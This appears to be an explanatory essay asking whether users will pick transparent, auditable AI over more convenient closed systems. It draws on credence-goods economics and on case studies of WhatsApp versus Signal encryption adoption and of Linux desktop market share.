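# Will users choose transparent, auditable AI over more convenient closed systems?

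## What is being chosen, and what would count as evidence

Most people use AI through a closed system, meaning a chatbot or other product whose maker keeps the model on its own computers and decides how much to disclose about it. Users rely on the maker's account of how it trained the model, what happens to their conversations and how it tested for dangerous behaviour. Other systems require less trust because their makers publish the model, its training data or evidence about the servers that run it, or let outside examiners in.

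An AI system that is easier to check usually has drawbacks for its user, which may include weaker answers, a longer setup or a missing feature. Whether users will accept these drawbacks matters to AI governance because many people in the field hope customers will reward companies that submit to checking, and so spread the practice without a law. People have faced similar choices between messaging apps, operating systems and search engines for decades, and much of the evidence comes from what they chose.

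### Transparency and auditability

Transparency is how much a maker discloses about what a system is, how it was built and what it does. Auditability is whether someone other than the maker can check the maker's claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that people often conflate the two, and defines auditability as a capacity for independent evaluation that even an opaque system can have. In one audit the paper cites, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, without access to its formula. They compared its scores with what defendants went on to do, and reported bias against Black defendants.

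The opposite case is more common in AI. A company publishes a long document about its own safety tests, and readers can't tell whether the tests went as described. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that such voluntary disclosures earn limited trust because nobody has verified them. They add that disclosing puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that stay quiet, because it gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to the company's weaknesses.

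Disclosure also comes in degrees. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone gives the example of nH Predict, a tool a US insurer used to set how long elderly patients received care. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. The insurer could have published both figures without revealing any of the tool's code.

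AI companies generally disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen of them on a 100-point scale and found an average of about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the criteria had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only one of the thirteen to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

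### Four products under one name

"Open" and "transparent" are loose words in this market, and at least four different things go by them.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. These are the billions of numbers the model uses to turn a question into an answer. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, test it as often as they like, and be sure that nobody else has altered it, but they can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore calls an AI system open source only if its developer releases the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open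 Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases meets the data requirement. A company that releases weights may also disclose little else about its models. Wan and colleagues found that two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 on their index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence, averaged 30.

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. The research institute Ai2 (2025) released Olmo 3 this way, including its entire 5.9-trillion-token training set (a token is a short word or part of one). The Swiss model Apertus is also fully open. Its makers say they left out material from websites that had opted out of automated collection, even where the opt-out came after the text was gathered. *Apertus*, the paper that introduced the model, contrasts this with releases whose data pipelines nobody can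 reproduce. With Apertus, an outsider willing to spend the time could test the claim about excluded websites. The drawback is lower quality. Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", one of its leaders said in the announcement by CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre that hosts the project.

Verifiable privacy is a property of the service rather than the model, so a provider can keep the weights secret and still give users evidence that it cannot read what they type. End-to-end encryption does this for messages, since only the people in a conversation can decrypt them. For AI, the nearest equivalent relies on remote attestation, in which a server provides cryptographic evidence of which software it is running.

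The last product is a safety audit, or at least a published safety report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for work by outside experts who verify a company's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out serious deception. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Even a sound audit soon becomes outdated, since a company may change its system within days. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, which is a reason to be careful with their case for more assessments, but gives little reason to doubt their admission that current ones establish little.

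### Why most buyers depend on experts

Very few customers will ever inspect a training set or a server's cryptographic evidence. Cofone calls part of the difficulty a literacy gap, where the knowledge needed to understand a system exists but the people it affects don't have it. Some of the material is also confidential for good reason, and only an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement can see it. For the ordinary buyer, then, "auditable" means that someone else could check the system and may already have done so.

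Economists classify the qualities of goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated qualities that a shopper can judge by inspection before buying, such as the style of a dress, from those that only use reveals, such as the taste of canned tuna. Products of the second sort are called experience goods. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) mentions dolphin-friendly fishing as an example. A buyer of canned tuna can check the price before buying and the taste by eating it, but still doesn't know afterwards whether the fishing harmed dolphins.

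A chatbot's attributes divide in much the same way. Anyone can see the subscription fee, and a few weeks' use gives a fair idea of whether the answers help. Whether the company deletes old conversations is a credence attribute, because users can't tell if it has kept its promise. *Privacy Uncertainty in the Context of Mobile Apps* (Aleem, Cavusoglu and Benbasat, 2017) describes this gap in knowledge as existing before the purchase and continuing after it.

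Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the situation to buying a car. Car buyers rely on standards, tests and certificates, rather than the dealer's word, to know that the brakes work. AI has no comparable established system, and its absence affects professionals too. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners reported in the same paper, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. If buyers cannot tell careful companies from those that copy their language, they discount everyone's claims, and the careful companies cannot recover the cost of their care. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car.

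Making quality easier to check may not be enough by itself. Dulleck and colleagues ran a market game with 936 participants in which sellers could deliver less than the customer needed. Legal liability for inadequate service made the market work much better, while letting customers verify which quality they had received made at best a minor difference. The game resembles a visit to a garage, where the seller also diagnoses the fault, so its results apply only loosely to chatbots.

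### What the checkable option costs

Convenience here means whatever a user gives up by choosing the more transparent product, whether quality, ease of use, features, contacts or money. With AI, quality may not be the largest loss. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what made open models hard to use, 27% named infrastructure costs, 24% maintenance and 17% poor performance.

Switching products has drawbacks, however good the new one is. A switching cost is the time and effort of changing from one product to another. A customer who moves to a better bank account, for example, must redirect a salary and a dozen bills. A network effect is a product's gain in value to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is more useful when more of its owner's neighbors have one. Someone who leaves a popular network for a better one therefore loses contacts, and no improvement in the product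 itself brings them back.

Other people never weigh the costs. The default is the option a person gets without choosing, like the ringtone that comes with a phone. Inattention is failing to reconsider a choice, even when switching would be easy and the person would prefer the alternative. Many people keep gym memberships for this reason. Inattentive and contented customers both stay, so an outside observer can't tell them apart.

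This complicates the usual contrast between stated preference (what people say they want) and revealed preference (what their choices show). If a man tells a pollster that he wants to eat more vegetables and then buys a frozen pizza, the purchase is some evidence of what he prefers. A pizza that arrives every week on a subscription he forgot about is weaker evidence.

### A simple rule for the choice

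Suppose that the closed product is the default. An attentive user moves to the auditable one when

**value placed on transparency × belief that the claim is true > quality gap + switching cost + lost contacts**

Belief is a probability between 0 and 1, and everything else is in money. An inattentive user keeps the default whatever the numbers are.

In this invented example, a user would pay $10 a month for an assistant that certainly could not read their conversations, but sees a 50% chance that the company offering one is telling the truth. The user values the loss from the private assistant's weaker answers at $4 a month, and the inconvenience of switching at $2 a month when spread over the time they expect to use it.

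| Situation | Value × belief | Costs | Attentive user has | Inattentive user has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 | Closed | Closed |
| An audit raises belief to 0.8 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 | Auditable | Closed |
| The quality gap halves | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | Auditable | Closed |
| Moving also loses contacts worth $8 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 | Closed | Closed |
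| The auditable product is the default | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | Auditable | Auditable |

At the starting point, this user values the auditable product slightly more than the closed one ($5 against $4) but doesn't switch, because switching involves $2 of trouble. It would be wrong to infer from this choice that they don't care about privacy. The belief at which they would switch is the costs divided by the value, which is 6/10, or 0.6. Where contacts are at stake, the same calculation gives 1.4. Since no probability can exceed 1, even a perfect audit would not make them switch in that case.

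Defaults affect a whole market even more. Suppose 70 of 100 users are inattentive and keep whatever comes preinstalled, while 10 of the other 30 value transparency enough to switch. The auditable product gets 10% of the market when it is the alternative and at least 80% when it is the default, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases. Market share is therefore weak evidence of demand unless one also knows the default. Surveys are weaker still, because respondents give up nothing by saying they value transparency. The most useful evidence comes from people who made a real choice with a known trade-off, ideally in an experiment that changed one term and kept the others fixed.

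*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could delegate decisions to AI systems chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the bad ones but did not make them delegate more often. Even a group that saw every relevant quality measure delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned roughly 20% less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one cause, but doubt or a preference for making one's own decisions could produce the same behaviour. Since accurate information did not get participants to delegate as often as would have earned them the most, an audit certificate might also have a limited effect on what users choose.

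The rule does not cover people who use two products side by side, or employees who have no say in which product they use. It also predicts what people choose but not whether they choose well, because a false claim that everyone believes attracts as many customers as a true one.

### From older products to AI

Older products can show how strongly the obstacles to choosing a more transparent product affect what people use. Messaging apps provide evidence about lost contacts, desktop operating systems about quality and switching costs, and search engines about defaults and inattention. There is little reason to expect people to be more attentive, or more willing to do paperwork, when the product is an AI model.

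The older cases are a weaker guide to how large each factor is for AI. The quality gap between open and closed AI models changes within months, while the gap between two desktop operating systems took years to change. Experts can read a messaging app's source code to establish how it encrypts a message, but nobody can yet read a model's weights to establish how it will behave. Most of the older cases also concern individuals choosing for themselves, whereas AI is also sold to businesses. Wan and colleagues found that AI companies selling mainly to businesses disclose considerably more than those selling to consumers. Business customers may insist on it, but thirteen companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

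Privacy, openness and safety are different goods, and evidence of demand for one is not evidence of demand for another. A closed assistant can be private, and whoever hosts an open-weight model can record every conversation with it. Running the model at home keeps those conversations private, but it also lets the owner remove the model's refusals to help with crimes. Privacy and safety can conflict because a company has to be able to read conversations to monitor them for misuse. The buyer of a private assistant gets the privacy, but when a safer model makes a cyberattack less likely, most of the people it protects are strangers. Their benefit is an externality, so it affects the buyer's choice only to the extent that the buyer cares about them.

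## WhatsApp, Signal and encrypted messaging

Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit, has competed since 2014 with WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. Both are free and use the same method of encryption. Signal publishes its code and keeps almost no data about its users, while WhatsApp's code is closed and the company collects a good deal more. Anyone who prefers the app that is easier to audit can install Signal in a few minutes, but they may lose contact with people who stay on WhatsApp.

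### What the encryption does and who can check it

On a service without end-to-end encryption, the company can read messages as they pass through its servers. With end-to-end encryption, the users' phones encrypt and decrypt the messages. Before Ana writes to Ben, each of their phones makes a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the company's server. Ana's phone then fetches Ben's public key and combines it with her private key, and Ben's phone combines her public key with his private key. Both calculations give the same secret number, which the company cannot work out from the public keys alone. The phones use that number to derive a new key for every message. Unless the service takes further measures, the company can still see that Ana wrote to Ben, and when.

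Ana and Ben can't see any of this, because an encrypted message looks the same on the screen as an unencrypted one. Encryption is therefore a credence attribute, and even Signal's users depend on experts to check it.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs about the part of Signal's code that sets up a one-to-one chat and renews its keys. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and five people completed the work in four weeks. The proofs hold even against an attacker who controls the network and Signal's servers. As a test, the researchers put two long-fixed flaws back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. A program checks the proofs, so a sceptic doesn't have to read them, but does have to trust some 26,000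 lines that define what "secure" means and how the machine code behaves. The proofs do not cover group chats, the servers or the code that generates keys.

A subpoena can give some evidence of what a company stores, which proofs about code don't establish. In October 2026 a US prosecutor demanded all the account information Signal had for four phone numbers. Three had no account. For the fourth, the same article reports, Signal handed over the time the account was created and the date it last connected. This is unusually good support for a privacy promise, because a company that had more information would be legally required to hand it over.

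### Moving to Signal, or waiting for WhatsApp

Most people with end-to-end encryption did not seek out an app with this kind of evidence behind it. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on the Signal protocol, an encryption method designed by Signal's developers, for all of its roughly one billion users. In the announcement, WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum gave as a personal reason that he had grown up in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely. Users only had to update the app. In terms of the rule in the previous section, they gave up no quality, did not have to switch apps and kept their contacts, so even those who did not value encryption ended up with it.

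WhatsApp now has more than three billion users, according to IANS's *WhatsApp's big plan* (2026). *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), a study by outside researchers, counts 137.9 million accounts in the United States, or 3.99% of the total. That implies about 3.46 billion accounts worldwide, though some people have more than one.

Signal's size is harder to establish. *Signal User Statistics*, compiled by the marketing site Backlinko, gives a "reported" figure of up to 100 million monthly users. In January 2021, *Leaving WhatsApp will be hard* put Signal at about 14 million users and WhatsApp at about 2 billion, a ratio of roughly 140 to one in WhatsApp's favor. If the newer figures are right, the ratio is now about 30 to one. Signal has grown much faster in percentage terms, but WhatsApp has added more than ten times as many users.

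Even after the 2016 change, WhatsApp is harder to check than Signal because its app is still closed. Users rely on Meta's description of it and on researchers who reverse-engineer it. The change also left Meta free to collect data about who uses the app and how, which became the subject of a public dispute in 2021.

### The privacy update of January 2021

In January 2021 WhatsApp notified its users that they had to accept new privacy terms to keep using the app. Many of them wrongly thought that Facebook could now read their messages or listen to their calls, as eMarketer's *WhatsApp* (2021) describes. The digital-rights group EFF, a frequent critic of Facebook, wrote at the time that there was "no reason to doubt the security" of message contents and that the issue was other data, such as phone numbers and how often people used the app.

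Most of that sharing was already happening. WhatsApp had passed such data to Facebook by default since 2016, when existing users had a short period to opt out. According to an explainer by Fortune (2021), the new terms mainly deleted the mention of that opt-out and added information for business users. Few people had reacted to the practice for more than four years, until WhatsApp interrupted them with a message they had to answer.

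The episode is useful evidence of what users want. People's choice of messenger usually reveals little about their preferences because they give it little thought, but a compulsory notice, followed by weeks of news coverage, made a very large number of people think about it at the same time. They could also download a free alternative with stronger privacy.

For *Caught in the Network* (2022), researchers Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose surveyed 1,525 WhatsApp users in Mexico, Spain, South Africa and the United Kingdom in February and May 2021. The updated terms took effect on 15 May (Threema, 2026). About 26% of the users, or 396 people, wanted to move at least some of their communication to another app because of the update, and 74% of them failed to do so. Only about 0.5% of the whole sample, or around eight people, uninstalled WhatsApp.

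The 396 were people who wanted to move at least some conversations, and they needed to move only some to count as successful. About 7% of the sample wanted to move conversations and did. The figures are self-reported and cover a few months in countries where WhatsApp was already popular, so they may not hold elsewhere. They do rule out the simplest explanation for WhatsApp's survival, that hardly anyone minded.

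Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* summarises three reasons researchers found for people not switching messaging apps. The largest was the network effect, as people's contacts stayed where they were. Differences in the apps' features also held people back. Finally, people felt that they were losing control over how their contacts were spread across apps. Someone who keeps family on one app and colleagues on another, for instance, may not want half of each group to move to a new one.

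Interviews from before the scandal had similar findings. *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), by Ruba Abu-Salma, Angela Sasse and colleagues, reports interviews with 60 people about the messengers they used and why. Small, scattered user bases and the inability to send messages from one app to another deterred people from secure tools more than clumsy design did. Most interviewees did not understand end-to-end encryption, and some thought it futile because they assumed that a capable attacker could break any encryption. In *Do People Actually Care About Data Privacy in Messaging Apps?*, a survey by Userlike, which sells messaging software, over 80% said they used their messenger because friends and family did.

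### Why a group stays when many of its members want to go

Contacts quickly become an obstacle to switching apps as a group grows. Suppose that 26% of people want to move, each independently of the others. Someone who wants to move a conversation with one friend will find that friend willing 26% of the time. In a group chat of five, the other four must all be willing, and the chance of that is 0.26 to the fourth power, or about 0.5%. (These results resemble the survey's figures only by coincidence.) Friends influence each other, so the true chances are better, but a group of any size still needs nearly everyone to agree on a new app at about the same time.

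Even if everyone who objects to the data collection agreed to switch together, that would not solve the problem. *Obfuscation and Shrouding with Network Effects*, by economists Georg Clemens and Mutlu Özcan, offers a model to explain why switching failed despite the outrage. It divides customers into "sophisticates", who dislike heavy data collection, and "naives", who don't perceive it as a harm. The established network waits until everyone has joined before it starts collecting data. The naives never leave, so a sophisticate who leaves loses contact with all of them. If contacts are worth $10 a month in total and 70% of them are naive, sophisticates who all leave together still lose $7 a month each, so leaving is worthwhile only for those who would pay more than that to escape the data collection.

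The timing in the model resembles WhatsApp's history. Facebook bought the company in 2014 and the data sharing began two years later, though a model can't show that anyone planned it. The model also assumes that nobody keeps both apps, but many people did in 2021.

People's contacts draw them to different apps in different countries. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* reports that the number of active WhatsApp accounts equals 95% of the population in South America and 80% in Europe, but only 4% in South Korea and 2% in Japan, where the local apps KakaoTalk and Line dominate. Koreans and Brazilians probably don't differ that much in their taste for features. People in each country use the app that the people they know already use, and WhatsApp's encryption did little to help it where that was another app.

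### Why the download figures mislead

News reports from the same weeks, by contrast, gave the impression that WhatsApp was emptying. Techlife News' *Whatsapp Growth Slumps As Rivals Signal, Telegram Rise* cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which counted 17.8 million Signal downloads from 5 to 12 January, up from 285,000 the week before. *Signal and Telegram downloads surge, passing Facebook chat tools* (Roberts, 2021) reports that Signal's monthly downloads rose from about 1.2 million to nearly 30 million.

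| Measure in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| Signal downloads in the week of 5–12 January | 17.8 million, about 60 times the week before |
| People in a Brazilian survey who planned to quit WhatsApp | 13.7% |
| Users in four other countries who wanted to move some conversations | 26% |
| Users in those countries who wanted to and succeeded | About 7% |
| Users in those countries who uninstalled WhatsApp | About 0.5% |

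The Brazilian figure comes from eMarketer and the last three from the Aarhus survey. The two sources cover different populations, so the rows don't follow one group of users through successive stages, but the gap between planning to quit and quitting is so wide that nationality probably doesn't explain it.

Downloads are a poor measure of switching because installing an app takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to using it. The app store records the same download whether someone moves their whole family to Signal or opens it once, finds few people they know and forgets about it. Installing Signal also doesn't remove WhatsApp. If 0.5% of WhatsApp's two billion users had uninstalled it, that would have been 10 million people, about a third of Signal's downloads that January. This is only a rough check because the survey isn't representative of users worldwide, but it is consistent with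 most people adding Signal rather than replacing WhatsApp.

Some of those added apps did stay in use, or Signal could not have grown as it has since. But a company hardly loses a user who keeps both apps. Several academic studies of the period also measured intentions. Farooq, Dahabiyeh and Javed (2023), in *When WhatsApp changed its privacy policy*, modelled the intention to quit as the result of two opposing forces, distrust and inertia. Schreiner and Hess, in an earlier survey of 220 German-speaking smartphone users, found that privacy made people more inclined to switch from WhatsApp to Threema. These results help explain why people consider leaving, but they don't show how many actually leave.

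Download counts also don't show whether users chose a more private service. Telegram had 15.7 million downloads in that same week in January, almost as many as Signal, but it does not use end-to-end encryption by default. Users have to start a "secret chat" to get it, and the company holds the keys to everything else. Anyone who left WhatsApp for Telegram to stop a company from reading their messages therefore moved to a service that could read their ordinary chats, which WhatsApp could not do.

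*Narratives* (2022), a study of app reviews, found that reviews of Telegram that discussed privacy rose by about 1,000% from their usual level around the time of WhatsApp's new privacy policy. Yet Telegram also collects user data, as the study notes from the app's own privacy policy. A few reviewers had doubts, and one had complained the year before that if the company boasted so much about privacy, it should show it. People did want privacy in January 2021, but many of them chose Telegram for a reputation it didn't deserve.

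### Optional encryption and default encryption

Encryption has also done badly as an option inside apps where people already had their contacts, so contacts can't explain everything. From 2016, Meta's Messenger app had an encrypted mode called Secret Conversations, which users had to find and start separately with each contact. In December 2023, Meta began to make end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats and calls in the app. People who had never heard of Secret Conversations then had encrypted chats with the same friends in the same app. To make the change, Meta's engineers had to rebuild features that had relied on servers being able to read messages.

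On Instagram, which Meta also owns, encryption was optional too, but Meta announced that it would remove it on 8 May 2026. Wicho (2026), in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado*, a post on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos, says the official reason was low use and calls it an excuse. The option had been off by default and was unavailable in many places. According to IANS's *Meta discontinues AI image generation feature within three days of launch* (2026), Meta had switched it off by July, reversing its earlier plans.

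Low use of a setting like this is weak evidence that people don't want it. Some Instagram users must have considered encryption and decided against it, but others never found the switch, didn't have it, or assumed their messages were already private. Meta may have had other reasons for removing the setting, since a company cannot scan encrypted messages for abuse or use their contents, but the reason it gave publicly was low use, which is what off-by-default settings tend to get. The minority who had made the effort to use encryption lost it. Signal takes the opposite approach, and says on its Mastodon profile that privacy "isn't an optional mode".

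The optional modes were at least easy to use once people found them. Earlier encryption tools were much harder to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people, all experienced with email, 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP 5.0, then the best-known encryption program for ordinary users. Only a third succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. Two of them realised immediately, but the third seemed to think the program had encrypted it. The program had an attractive graphical interface by the standards of its day, but users still had to understand what public and private keys were for, and several participants mistakenly used their own keys to encrypt messages to other people.

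The participants had enough motivation, at least within the experiment, and network effects weren't holding them back. They failed because the task itself was too hard. WhatsApp removed that task, and its users now exchange encrypted messages without knowing that keys exist. Search engines provide better-controlled evidence on defaults, but few examples are as large as WhatsApp.

### Who checks the keys

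With automatic encryption, Ana's phone gets Ben's public key from the company's server without verifying that the key is Ben's. A hacked or dishonestly run server could send her its own key instead, read her message, encrypt it again with Ben's real key and pass it on without either of them noticing. DeepMind's proofs for Signal don't cover this attack, because they assume that both people hold each other's correct keys from the start.

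The traditional protection against swapped keys is for users to check the keys themselves. Signal and WhatsApp can both display a 60-digit number calculated from the two people's keys. If Ana and Ben compare the number in person or over the phone and it matches, nobody has swapped a key. They can also scan a QR code from each other's screen.

In experiments, few people compare keys correctly without help. In *When SIGNAL Hits the Fan* (2016), Svenja Schröder and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind on 28 computer science students using Signal, and 21 failed to compare keys correctly. In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Elham Vaziripour and colleagues tested 36 pairs of people on WhatsApp, Viber and Messenger. After being told about possible threats, only 14% on average found and completed the check. When the researchers also explained why it mattered, 79% did, but they took an average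 of 11 minutes. The improvement shows that most people can do the check. But 11 minutes per contact is a long time to spend guarding against an attack that may never come, and outside a study no researcher tells users about the check.

A few careful users can help protect the rest by making mass surveillance risky. Suppose that people compare numbers in only one conversation in a thousand. If a company swapped the keys in 5,000 conversations chosen at random, the chance that nobody noticed would be 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or under 1%. If it attacked a single conversation, the chance of escaping notice would be 99.9%. The people most at risk from this kind of attack, such as journalists and dissidents, therefore get almost no protection from other people's checks.

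Key transparency lets software do the comparing. Marcela Melara and colleagues described a practical design called CONIKS in 2015, and WhatsApp introduced a system of this type in 2023. The company keeps a directory of every account and its current public key. It computes a fingerprint of the whole directory, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one entry, and publishes a new one with each update. When Ana's phone requests Ben's key, the server must send proof that the key is in the directory with the published fingerprint.

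The proof is short because the directory is arranged as a tree. The software computes a fingerprint for each pair of entries, then for each pair of those fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint remains at the top. To check one entry, Ana's phone needs only the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. With three billion accounts, a simple tree of this kind has about 32 levels, so the phone can check Ben's key with about 32 short fingerprints instead of downloading the directory.

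A server can now deceive Ana only by putting the false key in the directory, where Ben's phone can find a key that it didn't create, or by showing her a different directory from the one everyone else sees, in which case the fingerprints won't match. Independent auditors watch for mismatches and check that the company hasn't rewritten old entries. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began doing this for WhatsApp in 2024. WhatsApp users can see the result by opening a contact's encryption screen, without comparing any digits.

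The system can detect a false key but can't prevent one, and it works only if phones and auditors actually check. It also relies on the app to report the results accurately, and WhatsApp's app is closed. Within these limits, it gets ordinary people's keys checked even if they take no interest in the process, which two decades of better instructions had not achieved. AI assistants built so that the provider can't read the conversation also use a public record.

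### How far this applies to chatbots

People don't lose contact with their friends when they switch chatbots, so the 74% failure rate among people who wanted to switch messaging apps shouldn't be expected to hold for AI assistants. Of the reasons the Aarhus researchers found, only the differences in what the products can do apply directly to AI assistants.

The 26% who wanted to move are too generous an estimate of how many people would switch in a market without network effects. They said so during a scandal, and some were reacting to something that hadn't happened. Contacts also draw people to a new app as well as keeping them on an old one. One reviewer quoted in *Narratives* explained that many friends had made the switch "and I followed". Nobody has to follow a friend to a more private chatbot, so a scandal at an AI company might lose it more of the customers who are bothered by the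 scandal, but fewer of the others would follow them.

The findings about defaults are more reliable, because Messenger's and Instagram's users had the same contacts whether or not they turned encryption on. The comparison is still imperfect, since an encrypted chat involves two people. But an AI company that puts a privacy setting in a submenu should expect most users never to change it, and should be slow to conclude that they don't want it. Losing contacts also had little to do with the rush to Telegram. Millions of people picked the less private app for the sake of privacy, even though the difference was public and experts had explained it for years. Chatbot users can make the same mistake about products that are harder to compare.

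AI may be harder to check than encrypted messaging. Software can check WhatsApp's key directory because it only has to confirm that a certain key belongs to a certain account. A company's claim that its model won't help with a cyberattack covers every request anyone might type, so comparing fingerprints can't verify it.

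## Linux on the desktop

Linux is a free operating system whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute. Linus Torvalds released the first version in 1991. Strictly speaking, Linux is only the kernel, the core that controls the hardware. People install it as part of a complete package called a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Linux Mint. Someone who moves from Windows to Linux pays nothing for the software and doesn't lose touch with friends, as they might by leaving WhatsApp. Yet after more than thirty years, only about one desktop or laptop computer in twenty runs Linux.

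### Counting Linux users

Such figures usually come from StatCounter, a company that provides traffic statistics to websites. When someone opens a page that contains its code, the browser reports the operating system, and StatCounter adds the page view to that system's total. According to Linuxiac's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surpasses 10% in North America* (2026), StatCounter collects more than three billion page views a month from over a million sites and may revise its figures for 45 days. The results are shares of page views, so a person who opens 200 pages counts twenty times as much as one who opens ten.

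By this measure, Linux first passed 4% worldwide in early 2024, according to ITPro's *Linux just hit an all-time high share of the global desktop market*. It was down to 3.18% in December 2025, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 market share unexpectedly slips below 52%*, and to 2.88% in February 2026, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Market Share Statistics [March 2026 Report]* (2026). The figures from May onwards are from Pomeyrol's *Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter* (2026). The right-hand column below covers a different population, players who answer the monthly hardware survey by Valve (2026), the owner of the PC games shop Steam.

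| Month | Linux on StatCounter, worldwide | Linux on Steam |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3.18% | 3.19% |
| February 2026 | 2.88% | 2.23% |
| March 2026 | – | 5.33% |
| May 2026 | 3.81% | 3.99% |
| June 2026 | 5.59% (at first 4.39%) | – |
| July 2026 | 7.51% | – |
| August 2026 | 8.76% | 3.90% |
| September 2026 | 4.54% | 3.05% |
| November 2026 | 6.12% | – |

People don't change operating systems this fast. Part of the movement comes from page views that StatCounter couldn't identify. Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) lists the original June figures, in which the named systems add up to only 78.52%, so more than a fifth of the traffic was "Unknown". StatCounter later raised Linux from 4.39% to 5.59%. Dividing 4.39 by 0.7852 gives 5.59, so the company seems to have removed the unknown traffic and scaled up everything else. The revision therefore isn't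 new evidence of how many people use Linux.

The same adjustment explains only about a ninth of Linux's rise in North America, from 5.52% in June to 10.65% in July. Unknown traffic there fell from 9.24% to almost nothing, but removing it from the June figures and scaling up the rest would have brought Linux to only 6.08%. For reclassification to account for the whole rise, about 56% of the unknown traffic must have come from Linux machines. Linux Magazine's *Linux Surpasses Double-Digit Market Share* (2026) repeats a suggestion that the unknown traffic came from Linux users whose privacy tools made them hard to identify. But TechSpot's *Linux just cracked 10% desktop usage in North America* (2026) notes that Linux gained largely at the expense of Windows, which reclassification alone wouldn't produce.

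Bots are a better explanation. Windows Latest (2026) checked North American desktop traffic on Cloudflare Radar, which separates likely humans from likely bots. Over three months, Linux had about 4.7% of the human traffic, but 16% once automated traffic was included. Only a few bots need to get past StatCounter's filters to inflate its Linux share substantially. If six of every 100 page views came from bots on Linux machines, and Linux had 4.7% of the other 94, its total share would be 10.4%. StatCounter had warned of bots "adopting new methods to avoid detection" (quoted in disassociated, *Statcounter eliminates bot visits from their web analytics*, 2026).

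The difference between the United States and Canada also suggests that bots inflate Linux's measured share. Slashdot's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surpasses 10% in North America* (2026) gives Linux 11.87% in the United States in July and 3.83% in Canada. Americans are unlikely to use Linux at three times the Canadian rate, but the United States has far more of the data centres where bots run.

Linux Magazine also points to Valve's new Steam Machine, a Linux gaming computer that reportedly sold 15,000 units a week. If North America has 200 million PCs, raising Linux's share by five percentage points would require ten million machines, about thirteen years of sales at that rate.

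Steam's figures have problems too, partly because the mix of respondents changes. In September 2026 the share of respondents using Steam in Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 points, to 31%, while Linux's share fell by 0.85 points. Even if none of the Simplified Chinese users ran Linux, the change in the sample would explain less than half of that fall.

Some growth remains after these corrections. Langner (2026), in *LinuxPULSE*, compares StatCounter, Steam and Mozilla's count of Firefox users, and finds that Linux's share averaged between 3.7% and 6.7% from September to November 2026. Most of the three sources were higher than a year earlier. About 5% is a reasonable estimate, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

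### Why so few people install it

Almost every new PC that isn't a Mac comes with Windows. To replace it, the owner has to back up their files, write Linux to a USB stick, start the computer from it and decide what to do with the existing disk. Microsoft's contracts once discouraged manufacturers from offering anything else. Until a settlement with the US government in 1994, many manufacturers paid Microsoft for every PC they shipped, including those without its software.

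Users face other difficulties after installation. Programs such as Photoshop have no Linux version, because developers write for the system that most customers have. Printers and Wi-Fi cards may not work properly if their makers wrote drivers, the software that operates a device, only for Windows. Users also have to relearn ordinary tasks. ITPro blames the learning curve and the confusing number of distributions for Linux's failure to rival Windows.

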